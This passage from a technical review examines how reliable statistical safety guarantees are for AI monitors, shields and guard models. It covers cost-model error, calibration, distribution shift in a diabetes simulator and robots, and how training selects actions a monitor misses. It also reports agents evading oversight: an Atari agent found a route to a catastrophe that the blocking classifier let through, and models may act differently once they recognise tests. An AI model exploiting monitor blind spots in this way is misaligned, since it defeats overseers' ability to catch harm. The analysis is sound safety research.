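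The same is true of a second experiment, which varied the threshold for models based on Llama3.2-3B. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial.

Some evidence comes from a different judge. The paper calls it GPT-4, though the appendix specifies the smaller model gpt-4o-mini. It compared answers from the two methods to 100 new prompts and chose the less harmful one:

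| Base model | HC-RLHF less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 18% | 33% |

If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap as large as the one for Llama would arise by chance about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF does better in both rows, so it is probably the less harmful method. But a comparison can't supply the missing term, because it ranks two answers without establishing whether either is acceptable.

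Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes prompts in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Harmful requests that were rare in training may become common, and users may rephrase their requests to evade detection. They leave both problems to future work.

### InferenceGuard and a budget for each answer

A limit on every answer is stronger than a limit on the average. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit for a method that controls how a language model generates text without changing its weights. They treat generation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

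Each token can incur a safety cost, and the discounted total for an answer must not exceed a budget d. To enforce this, the method adds a budget tracker z to the state. It starts at d, and after a token with cost c it becomes

> z′ = (z − c)/γ.

With d = 10 and γ = 0.999, a token that costs 4 leaves a budget of about 6.006. The remaining 6 is divided by γ because later costs count for slightly less. ProSh keeps a similar running budget, but its theorem limits only the expected cost. Here, the task cost becomes infinite as soon as the tracker reaches zero.

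Theorem 2 follows almost at once. If answers that exceed the budget had any positive probability, however small, the expected task cost would be infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore exceeds the budget with probability zero, which is what mathematicians mean by "almost surely". The theorem applies to an optimal policy for the modified problem, and it has these premises:

- A policy with a finite cost exists. If the cost model scored even a polite refusal as over budget, as the lock-picking example suggests it might, there would be no such policy for that prompt.
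- The system actually finds the optimal policy.
- Safety costs are never negative. Ji and colleagues call this natural for language models, but the average costs they report for the safer models are negative. The tracker would still keep the total within the budget, but harmless text could then earn credit for harmful text later in the answer.

The theorem has no error term for the cost model. Staying within the budget is its definition of safety.

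InferenceGuard, the practical version, replaces the optimal policy with a search and the infinite penalty with a large finite one. The search generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A critic with 0.7 billion parameters predicts whether each unfinished answer will end within the budget. If no continuation looks safe, the search tries once more, avoiding the tokens it used before, and then continues from whatever candidates it has.

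Ji and colleagues tested it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with two base models, Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3. Only Beaver-7B-v3 had safety training.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: safety rate | Alpaca-7B: seconds per answer | Beaver-7B-v3: safety rate | Beaver-7B-v3: seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47% | 1.1 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
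| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

The search returned an answer within budget for 91.04% of prompts. This doesn't contradict the theorem's probability-one guarantee, because the search doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises. It considers a limited number of continuations, relies on a critic that can be wrong, and returns an answer even if every candidate is over budget. The theorem explains why the tracker is a sensible design, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the software.

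The 100% safety rate for Beaver is a measurement too. It counts an answer as safe if its cumulative learned cost is at most 10. If the measurement covers all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, the 95% upper limit on the share of over-budget answers is about 0.09%. That would be an excellent result if staying within the budget meant that an answer was safe in the ordinary sense. According to the appendix, however, the same cost model was used to train the critic, guide the search and judge the results. Ji and colleagues print sample answers but report no error rate for the cost model. The search makes that error more important, because choosing the best of many candidates by a score also favours candidates whose cost the model underestimates.

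A method can achieve a high safety rate without giving useful answers. ARGS, a competing method that chooses one token at a time, reached a safety rate of 98.4% with Beaver when it used the cost model alone, but its average reward was close to zero. In the printed example, it answers a question about counterfeit goods with an ungrammatical fragment that contains little for the cost model to penalize.

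### Testing the classifier inside the system

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, use the monitor's measured errors when they decide whether to allow an action. A classifier labels each possible action as harmful or harmless. The system keeps a set of labelled cases, the internal test data, and counts how often the classifier gives each verdict on harmful and on harmless cases. Bayes' rule then turns a verdict into a probability of harm. For a "harmless" verdict,

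> P(harmful | "harmless") = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)),

where p is the share of harmful cases before the verdict, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. With p = 10%, m = 5% and f = 10%, the result is 0.6%, and an answer passes if the user permits a risk of 1%. With p = 30%, the result is 2.3%, and the same answer fails. The user has to supply p, so it is a further premise.

Because the system also trains on the internal test data, the classifier may do better on those cases than on new ones. To compensate, the method counts a harmful case as missed if any output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output would have produced a "harmless" verdict. Theorem 1 guarantees that the resulting error rates are conservative if ξ is "sufficiently large". The required ξ depends on how well the test data cover the possible inputs and how fast the classifier's output can change between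 similar inputs.

In the language experiment, Kim and colleagues set ξ to 200,000 divided by the number of test cases. This formula can't establish that ξ is large enough, because it depends only on the number of cases and doesn't account for how fast the output changes. The method could also need an extreme amount of data. Under their scaling law, an error rate of α requires at most a constant times α^(−k) test cases, where k is the number of input dimensions. Text has far more than ten dimensions, and even with ten, halving the error rate multiplies that maximum by 1,024.

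In the language experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and a smaller classifier checked them. If no candidate passed, the system returned an apology instead of an answer. The rate of harmful answers stayed below the permitted level at every setting. However, the labels in the internal test data came from Safe RLHF's pretrained cost model, so Kim and colleagues measured how often their classifier disagreed with another learned model rather than with people.

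This still narrows the gap, because it splits the missing term in two:

The share of answers that are harmful and pass the classifier is at most the share that the cost model labels harmful and the classifier passes, plus the share that are harmful but that the cost model labels harmless.

The framework estimates and controls the first share on the right but doesn't measure the second, the cost model's misses. In a driving task from Safety Gym, the simulator supplied the labels, so there was no second share. The revised abstract reports 3 collisions in 10 million actions, against 1,000 to 3,000 for a standard method with similar performance. That figure is much stronger evidence of safety than the language result, because the simulator's collision labels don't depend on a cost model.

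### How often do people disagree with a cost model?

Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on absolute labels (harmful or harmless) instead of comparisons, which gives its scores a fixed zero. The model agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

This figure can go straight into the inequality for yes-or-no harm. The cost model's misses can't exceed its total disagreement, so

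> share of harmful answers ≤ share of flagged answers + 8%,

provided the test cases resemble the answers in use. Even if the cost model flagged nothing, up to 8% of answers could be harmful. The true figure may be much lower, because the 8% includes false alarms. Only a separate miss rate would tighten the bound. Redwood Research did measure one for its injury classifier, but that classifier looked for a single, fairly concrete kind of harm.

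The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't include the 8%. The training objective subtracts a penalty of λ times any excess of the average learned cost over the limit d. According to the theorem, the optimal policy exceeds d by at most ε if λ ≥ R/ε, where R is the largest absolute reward. This condition is too weak by a factor of two. Rewards between −R and R can differ by 2R, so a policy can gain 2R by breaking the limit, and with λ = R/ε that gain is enough to offset the penalty for an excess of 2ε. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed λ without knowing R, so their experiments don't rely on the theorem. Their better evidence is that human evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

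Agreement with people also depends on the rule those people follow. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. Under that rule, a correct explanation of how locks work may count as harmful, while a team that considered intentions would label it harmless. So the h in the inequality is undefined until someone writes down a rule, and a miss rate measured under one rule doesn't carry over to another.

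### Bounds that take the judge as given

Newer work makes the statistics more rigorous but still assumes a judge of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A "safety oracle", which can be a list of forbidden words, a neural classifier or a human moderator, decides what is harmful. Nazeri and colleagues describe access to such an oracle as a standard assumption in offline testing.

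Their upper limit comes from the exact binomial interval, and their new lower limit needs no confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 10, 4 and 1 in 100 million, the model's total probability of giving a harmful answer is at least 15 in 100 million. The search finds such answers by pushing the model's internal activity in a direction typical of harmful text, much as Angell and colleagues do for importance sampling. A poor search finds fewer answers, which makes the lower limit looser but still valid.

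The lower limit remains valid when the oracle misses a harmful answer, because a miss can only lower it, but a false alarm can make it too high. Developers can check for false alarms by reading the answers that the search found. They need to read complete answers, because the method assumes that a text which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, while people may judge a threat less harshly if the next sentence condemns it. A guarantee of safety requires the upper limit, which remains valid despite false alarms but becomes too low when the oracle misses harmful answers. To find those misses, people would have to search through all the answers that the oracle passed as harmless.

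## How far does a bound fall when the monitor is miscalibrated?

Many monitors give each action a probability of danger instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the shield compares this with a threshold. The warehouse robot's shield might allow an action if the estimated risk is at most 1%. Whether the actual risk is also at most 1% depends on the monitor's calibration, which is how closely its estimates match how often the danger occurs. If a calibrated monitor estimates a 1% risk for each of 10,000 actions, about 100 of them are dangerous. If 300 are, the monitor underestimates their risk.

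The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test cases into bins by stated risk, find the gap in each bin between the average stated risk and the observed frequency of danger, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Suppose one bin holds 900 of 1,000 actions, with an average stated risk of 1%, but 3% of them are dangerous. A second bin holds the other 100, with an average stated risk of 60%, and 60% of them are dangerous. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.018.

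A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. For the robot, such a monitor would rate every proposal at 2%. With a threshold of 1% it would block everything, and with a threshold of 3% it would have a miss rate of 100%.

### What a threshold guarantees

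Suppose the shield admits every action with a stated risk of at most t. The average risk of an admitted action is the true frequency of danger among those actions, which can be higher than t. To bound it, let E be the calibration error and A the share of actions that the shield admits. Averaged over all actions, the true risk exceeds the stated risk by at most E. In the worst case the whole excess falls on the admitted actions, so

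> average risk of an admitted action ≤ t + E/A.

For t = 1%, E = 0.02 and A = 95%, this gives 0.01 + 0.02/0.95, or 3.1%. If the risk is at most 1% at every step, whatever has happened before, the robot gets through 100 steps safely with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 3.1% per step, this lower bound falls to about 4%, even though a calibration error of 0.02 would look excellent in a published comparison.

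The same calibration error weakens the bound more when the shield is stricter, because the excess risk may be concentrated in fewer actions. If the shield admits only 10% of proposals, the bound on the average risk of those admitted is 21%.

### Why the average says little about scores near the threshold

The 3.1% is a worst case, and a calibration error of 0.02 can also produce no excess risk. Suppose the monitor rates 5% of proposals at 50% when their true risk is 90%. This adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the ECE, but the shield blocks those proposals anyway. Now suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a stated risk just under 1%, and all of these proposals are dangerous. They add only 0.001 to the ECE, but the shield lets them all through. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that nearly empty bins barely affect the ECE, and the bins near a threshold may be nearly empty.

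Binning can also hide errors completely. With the common choice of ten equal bins, the lowest bin runs from 0% to 10%. Suppose half the actions in it have a stated risk of 0.5% and a true risk of 4%, while the other half have a stated risk of 5% and a true risk of 1.5%. The stated and true risks both average 2.75%, so the measured gap is zero. But a shield with a threshold of 1% admits only the first half, whose true risk is four times the permitted level.

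Studies of classifiers usually bin cases by confidence in the verdict instead of by estimated risk. A monitor that estimates a 1% risk has 99% confidence in the verdict "safe", so that case shares a bin with alarms raised at 99% confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the expected calibration error (ECE), called the positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This is still too broad for a shield because it includes overconfident alarms. To bound the risk of admitted actions, engineers need to know how often actions with an estimated risk below the threshold are dangerous. They can count these cases directly and calculate an exact binomial interval, without the ECE.

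### When the true error is three times the assumed one

The bounds from earlier sections respond to a larger error as follows:

| Source of error | Assumed | Actual | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected danger per step, over 100 steps | 0.001 | 0.003 | probability of staying safe falls from 90% to 74% |
| World-model error per step, over 15 steps | 0.001 | 0.003 | added risk rises from 1.5% to 4.5% |
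| Safety critic's largest error, discount 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | slack in the expected cost rises from 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Calibration error, threshold 1%, 95% admitted | 0.02 | 0.06 | average risk of an admitted action rises from 3.1% to 7.3% |

The world-model error and the critic's slack triple, and the probability of failure in the first row nearly triples, from 9.5% to 26%. How much this matters depends on the margin. A shield that reserves 5 percentage points for world-model error still has enough margin when that error rises to 4.5 points. Some guarantees are lost all at once. SABRE's holds only if at least one of its candidate classifiers is perfect.

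Bounds with an exponential form can fall much faster. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a world model together with a barrier function h, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the simplest case, the planner keeps only action sequences for which the world model predicts that h will not fall on average. If this holds in the real system, each step's variance is at most σ² and h never drops more than δ below its expected value, then

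> P(h < 0 within K steps) ≤ (v/(λ + v))^(λ + v) × e^λ,

where λ is the starting value of h divided by δ, and v = Kσ²/δ². For a starting value of 0.5, K = 100, σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 (invented figures), the bound is 0.05%.

The theorem's conditions concern the real system, but the planner enforces them in the learned model, and the bound has no term for the difference between the two. If the model overstates the expected value of h by up to η per step, the same proof works after subtracting Kη from the starting value. The bound rises to 0.6% with η = 0.001 and 21% with η = 0.003, and it is vacuous with η = 0.005. Tripling the error multiplies the bound by nearly 40 because the original figure relied on a wide safety margin, which the error reduces.

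Models that estimate their own uncertainty have a similar problem. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) warns that a region that should contain 90% of future states according to an approximate model may actually contain fewer, so a plan that looks safe can end in a collision. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the model's standard deviation is two thirds of the true value. Then 27% of states fall outside the 90% region instead of 10%, and 2.8% fall outside the 99.9% region instead of 0.1%. These are 2.7 and 28 times the stated risks, so the same miscalibration multiplies the risk more when the permitted risk is smaller.

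### How well calibrated are guard models?

A guard model is a language model trained to flag harmful prompts or answers. An earlier audit, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), found overconfidence in nine of them. Two studies from September 2026 provide newer measurements. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guards and six general-purpose models on about 200 texts from each of seven safety datasets, half of them harmful, leaving out one dataset for the guards. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards, including their own, on seven datasets that partly overlap with Hu's. Both studies included these three guards:

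| Guard | Miss rate (Hu) | ECE (Hu) | Average ECE (Lek and colleagues) | Lowest and highest ECE on a dataset (Lek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.021 and 0.238 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.095 | 0.025 and 0.266 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.119 | 0.025 and 0.211 |

Each guard's ECE varies by a factor of eight or more between datasets, so a single average doesn't reliably predict its calibration on new material. WildGuard's ECE is highest on a dataset that contains only harmless prompts, where its errors can only be false alarms. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its policy is narrower, covering only four types of harm.

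LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed themselves, has the lowest average ECE in the second study, 0.0875. It hides parts of the text and checks which assumption, that the text is safe or that it is unsafe, lets it reconstruct them better, whereas other guards predict a verdict from the text. Its ECE is still almost nine times a threshold of 1%. Because the ECE gives confident mistakes no special weight, the researchers also counted verdicts that were wrong despite a confidence above 90%. That count comes closer to the measure required for a shield, but it combines misses with false alarms.

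Hu also calculated the ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. The general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B had an overall ECE of 0.127, one of the two lowest among the six models, but its ECE on harmful texts was 0.310, and it missed 54% of them. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall ECE, at 0.368, but only 0.030 on harmful texts. It flagged nearly everything, including 85% of the harmless texts. Someone who chose between the two by overall ECE would pick OLMo, even though it misses seven times as many harmful texts as Llama.

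Calibration depends on the share of harmful cases in the test data, while the miss rate does not. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on data where 2% of cases are harmful, and then an attack raises that share to half. If the harmful cases are of the same kind as before, Bayes' rule implies that cases the monitor rates at 1% risk now have a true risk of 33%. Conversely, a monitor calibrated on a balanced dataset overstates the risk in ordinary use, which makes it too cautious. An expected calibration error (ECE) measured on half-harmful test data therefore doesn't describe calibration at the base rate a deployed monitor will face.

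### What recalibration changes

The standard remedy is temperature scaling. A network's probability corresponds to a raw score, the logarithm of the odds, and temperature scaling divides this score by a constant T. Values of T above 1 pull every probability towards 50%. Engineers choose T on held-out cases. Hu needed values from 2.7 to 9.0 for the six general-purpose models, so all of them were overconfident:

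| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Miss rate, before and after | False alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.038 | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 0.037 | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.051 | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 0.048 | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 7.7% | 84.8% |

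Calibration improved by a factor of about three to six, but the models made exactly the same mistakes. Their verdicts depend on whether the probability of harm exceeds 50%, and dividing the score by a constant never moves the probability across that threshold.

After temperature scaling, a shield with a threshold of 1% would block far more text. With Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a stated risk of 0.1% becomes about 25%, and only texts with an original stated risk below about 4 in 10 trillion would still pass. The shield would miss less harm, but only because of this extra blocking. Since scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, engineers could get the same result by lowering the threshold on the original scores. Recalibration shows them where the threshold should be, but it doesn't make the monitor better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Even the lowest remaining error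 in the table, 0.035, is too large to support a threshold of 1%.

These six models are old and small by current standards. Hu also tested the newer gpt-5.4-mini, which missed 19.4% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless ones. Its interface doesn't provide the probabilities behind its verdicts, so an outside developer can't measure its ECE from them or apply temperature scaling to them.

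Training can also change the order of the scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training that makes guard models more robust to changes in wording. This training improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did, or more, while maintaining or improving accuracy.

### A diabetes shield and its safety margin

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) lets readers compare a theorem's assumed error with a measured one. Kwon, Lamp and Feng built a simulator of people with diabetes, in which a policy recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A patient below 70 mg/dL has hypoglycaemia, which can be acutely dangerous.

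The researchers trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each time on a single virtual patient, then tested each policy for seven simulated days on nine other patients, whose bodies absorb food and respond to insulin differently. Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients in the target range 83% to 89% of the time, but the unseen patients only 74% to 78% of the time. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, where it kept patients in range 37% of the time.

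To correct this without retraining, the shield uses a learned model that predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours, in 24 steps. It pairs each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and predicts the result. It then penalises combinations whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold. The 10 mg/dL between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 is a margin for prediction error.

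The error premise uses two numbers. A predictor is (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action, the probability is at least 1 − α that it never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. The theorem states:

If the predictor is (ε, α)-reliable and the shield's threshold is the clinical limit plus ε, then after any permitted action, glucose stays at or above the clinical limit for the two hours with probability at least 1 − α.

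Predicted glucose stays at or above 80 throughout any permitted action. If the prediction is never more than 10 too high, then true glucose never falls below 70.

The definition has to hold in every situation where the shield is used, but a test set can establish α only on average. With only that average guarantee, the risk of a permitted action is at most α divided by the share of actions that the shield permits, as with the calibration error.

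Kwon and colleagues did not estimate α. They set the margin at about twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL, and they acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the predictor being reliable. If the error at each step were Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 4.42 mg/dL, the model would have about a 1.2% chance of overestimating by more than 10 mg/dL at each step. Over 24 steps, the union bound would then allow an α of up to 28%.

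The error was much larger for unseen patients. The paper's appendix gives the average absolute error after the model had adapted to each patient's recent data:

| Average error, mg/dL | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with an insulin pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the margin of 10. These averages include underestimates, so they don't determine α. But under the same Gaussian assumption, the model would overestimate by more than 10 at a given step about 16% of the time even in the group with the lowest error, and about 40% of the time for children with type 1 diabetes. Since α covers all 24 steps, it would be at least as high as the rate for a single step. Adapting the model to each patient had reduced the average error by only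 1% to 10%.

The software also departs from the theorem by penalizing flagged actions, which makes them less likely but doesn't forbid them. At the weakest setting, a flagged action that the policy would have chosen 99% of the time still has a probability of about 40%. The shield also switches off its predictive check while glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that includes the clinical limit, because the researchers found that the check was too sensitive to noise there.

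Nevertheless, the shield helped. These are results on unseen patients for two widely used algorithms:

| Diabetes type | Algorithm | Time in target range, without and with shield | Rate of low-glucose events, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | CPO | 81.7% → 86.9% | 12.4% → 5.5% |
| Type 1 | PPO-Lag | 78.7% → 85.8% | 13.3% → 4.0% |
| Type 2 with a pump | CPO | 82.3% → 95.2% | 8.8% → 3.9% |
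| Type 2 with a pump | PPO-Lag | 80.1% → 93.6% | 6.2% → 3.0% |
| Type 2 without a pump | CPO | 75.8% → 80.2% | 16.5% → 9.7% |
| Type 2 without a pump | PPO-Lag | 77.6% → 81.8% | 17.4% → 9.4% |

The average rate of low-glucose events fell in all 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, though in some by only about a percentage point. A simpler shield with fixed rules often reduced these events further, but it caused more high glucose. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the simpler shield cut the low-glucose rate to 3.5% but raised the high-glucose rate from 2.0% to 14.2%, compared with 2.4% under the predictive shield. An inaccurate prediction can evidently still be good enough to rank the options. These results are useful evidence for the predictive shield, but they don't test the theorem, which gives no particular event rate without a value for α.

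### Setting the margin from measured errors

The nine unseen patients in each group would have been enough for a rough conformal margin. Engineers could record the largest overestimate for each patient and use the highest of the nine as ε. If a new patient is exchangeable with those nine, the probability that the predictor's overestimate exceeds ε at any time during a run of the same length is at most 1 in 10. For children with type 1 diabetes, even a margin equal to their average error, applied at both ends, would narrow the permitted range from 70–180 to 100–150, and the largest error must be bigger than the average. A margin of 55 or more would leave at most one permitted value.

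Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the true dynamics lie within a learned model's stated margin of error. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption very common and notes that engineers can recalibrate a neural network's predictions one step ahead. But a shield that looks 24 steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so calibrating single steps isn't enough. *HopCast* (2025) describes how prediction errors build up quickly over long simulations and lead planners to choose actions that are too optimistic or too cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a model calibrated on average may still be miscalibrated for rare, safety-critical subgroups. The children in the diabetes study show how large the difference between groups can be.

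The robot shield in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies temperature scaling to the predicted collision probability, measures the disagreement among several predictions, and then sets the rejection threshold by conformal prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the safety filter during the run, using estimates of the world model's current prediction error. This filter was safer than existing methods in simulation and on real hardware. Like the conformal shield, however, it can break the theorem's exchangeability assumption, because the calibration runs may not contain the recovery actions it triggers.

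## Does the measured error rate still hold once the agent's behaviour changes?

A monitor's miss rate depends on the distribution of cases it is given, and the agent's policy helps determine that distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor misses every dangerous proposal involving a glass partition and catches all the others. If retraining raises the share of dangerous proposals that involve glass partitions from 1% to 30%, the miss rate also rises from 1% to 30%. To keep using an old measurement, engineers have to know how much the new policy's cases differ from those in the test.

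### How far a measured rate carries over

Let u be the probability that a decision produces an undetected danger, which was qm = 0.0002 in the robot example. A case is a state together with a proposed action, and u is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases that are dangerous and that the monitor passes. If the new policy makes no dangerous case more than k times as likely as in the test data, then no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of k, so

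> u_new ≤ k × u_old.

For k = 10, the robot's rate rises to at most 0.002, and the union bound over 100 decisions rises from 2% to 20%. The bound doesn't require knowing which cases the monitor misses, because it allows for all of them becoming k times as likely.

The bound applies to u, not to the miss rate alone. If training teaches the robot to avoid every danger the monitor would flag and changes nothing else, the only dangerous proposals left are the ones the monitor passes. The monitor's miss rate is then 100%, but the robot collides no more often than before.

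Finding k is difficult. If the new policy can reach a dangerous case that could never have occurred in the test, k is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. Even small changes to a policy can compound over a run. Suppose that in every state, the new policy takes each action with at most r times the old policy's probability. The warehouse responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so any run of H decisions becomes at most r^H times as likely. Over 100 decisions, this factor is 2.7 for r = 1.01 and about 14,000 for r = 1.1.

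A model can also behave differently in tests and in use because it recognises the tests. If it does something only outside tests, k is infinite, however many tests are run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

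### A robot guarantee with an unknown density

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a theorem that contains k under another name. The paper splits a robot's policy into two networks. A large network interprets camera images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers. Then a small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines that list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action.

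The small network is simple enough to analyse. A verifier searches its possible inputs for regions where the small network obeys the safety rules regardless of the large network's output. The robot acts freely in these certified regions, and a shield checks its actions elsewhere. The verifier relies on random sampling, so it can certify some unsafe inputs by mistake. Corsi and colleagues aimed for 99.99% confidence that such inputs make up at most ρ = 0.5% of the certified volume.

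Their Proposition 1 limits the rate of safety violations per step to

> ρ × (highest density of visited states) × (certified volume).

The certified volume is a share of all possible inputs. The density is 1 everywhere if the robot visits all inputs equally often, and above 1 wherever it spends more time than that. The proposition is therefore the transfer bound for a monitor tested on uniformly random inputs, with the highest density as k. It also assumes that the shield makes no mistakes outside the certified region.

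In the indoor navigation task, the verifier certified 78.9% of the inputs, so ρ times the volume is 0.39%. The bound becomes vacuous once the highest density exceeds about 250. A density that high is easy to reach because the safety sensor measures distances along 11 laser rays. If 8 of the 11 readings always stay within one half of their range, the readings occupy at most 1/256 of the volume, so the density must be at least 256 somewhere. If the sensor also reports its maximum of 3 metres whenever nothing is nearer, as such sensors often do, that single value has a positive probability and the density has no upper limit.

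Corsi and colleagues report no value for the density, so the proposition gives no violation rate for their robots. Their design does separate the certificate from the density well. Retraining the large network leaves ρ and the certified volume unchanged, because the certificate covers everything that network could send. Only the density changes, and it would need a new bound for each new policy.

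Two further propositions multiply the same density by the uncertified volume to bound how often the robot needs its shield and how much the shield can reduce its reward. For indoor navigation the uncertified volume is 21.1%, so at any density above about 5 the bound on shield use exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

The experimental results were better than the theory requires. In simulation, the shielded robots had no violations in any of four set-ups, compared with rates of up to 2.7% without the shield. In one set-up, however, shielding reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. The exact binomial interval for 0 in 18 still includes a collision rate of 15%, and it applies only to the policy used in those runs.

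### Drift and selection

The transfer bound treats all changes in behaviour alike, but some are much more dangerous than others. Drift is a change in the cases for reasons unrelated to the monitor's mistakes, as when the robot starts to serve a new aisle. It can as easily make missed cases rarer as more common.

The monitor blocks the dangerous actions it detects, so training does not reinforce them, even those that would have earned a high reward. The agent can still take the dangerous actions the monitor misses, and training makes these more frequent if they earn a high reward.

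Suppose the robot generates 16 candidate actions at each decision and takes the one with the highest expected reward among those the monitor passes. Each candidate has a 0.0002 chance of being an undetected danger. The chance that at least one such candidate is available is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^16 ≈ 0.32%.

If dangerous actions that the monitor misses are no more rewarding than other actions, the robot still takes one in about 0.02% of decisions. If they are always the most rewarding, perhaps because squeezing past a person saves time, the robot takes one whenever one is available. The probability of a collision in a run of 100 decisions then rises from 2% to 27%, even though the monitor and the source of candidates are unchanged.

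Choosing the best of 16 candidates cannot make any action more than 16 times as likely, so k is at most 16 here, and the transfer bound is almost exact. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Over millions of updates, it can make the new policy always propose an action that the original policy almost never proposed.

### Three Atari games and a classifier

In an early experiment, one monitor withstood this pressure and another did not. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defined one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked any action that was about to cause one. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, set its threshold to avoid misses, and let it take over the blocking.

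| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

The Road Runner result comes from a later version of the classifier. With an earlier version, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they became almost as frequent as with no oversight. In this game, an agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. The classifier blocked the usual way to do this, but the agent eventually came across another in a part of the screen that looked unlike the rest. Training reinforced this method because it earned a lot of points.

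A test during the first few million frames would have found a low death rate and missed the problem. The failure was due partly to selection and partly to wrong labels in the classifier's training data. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, the retrained classifier had fewer mistakes for the agent to find and let through a twentieth as many deaths.

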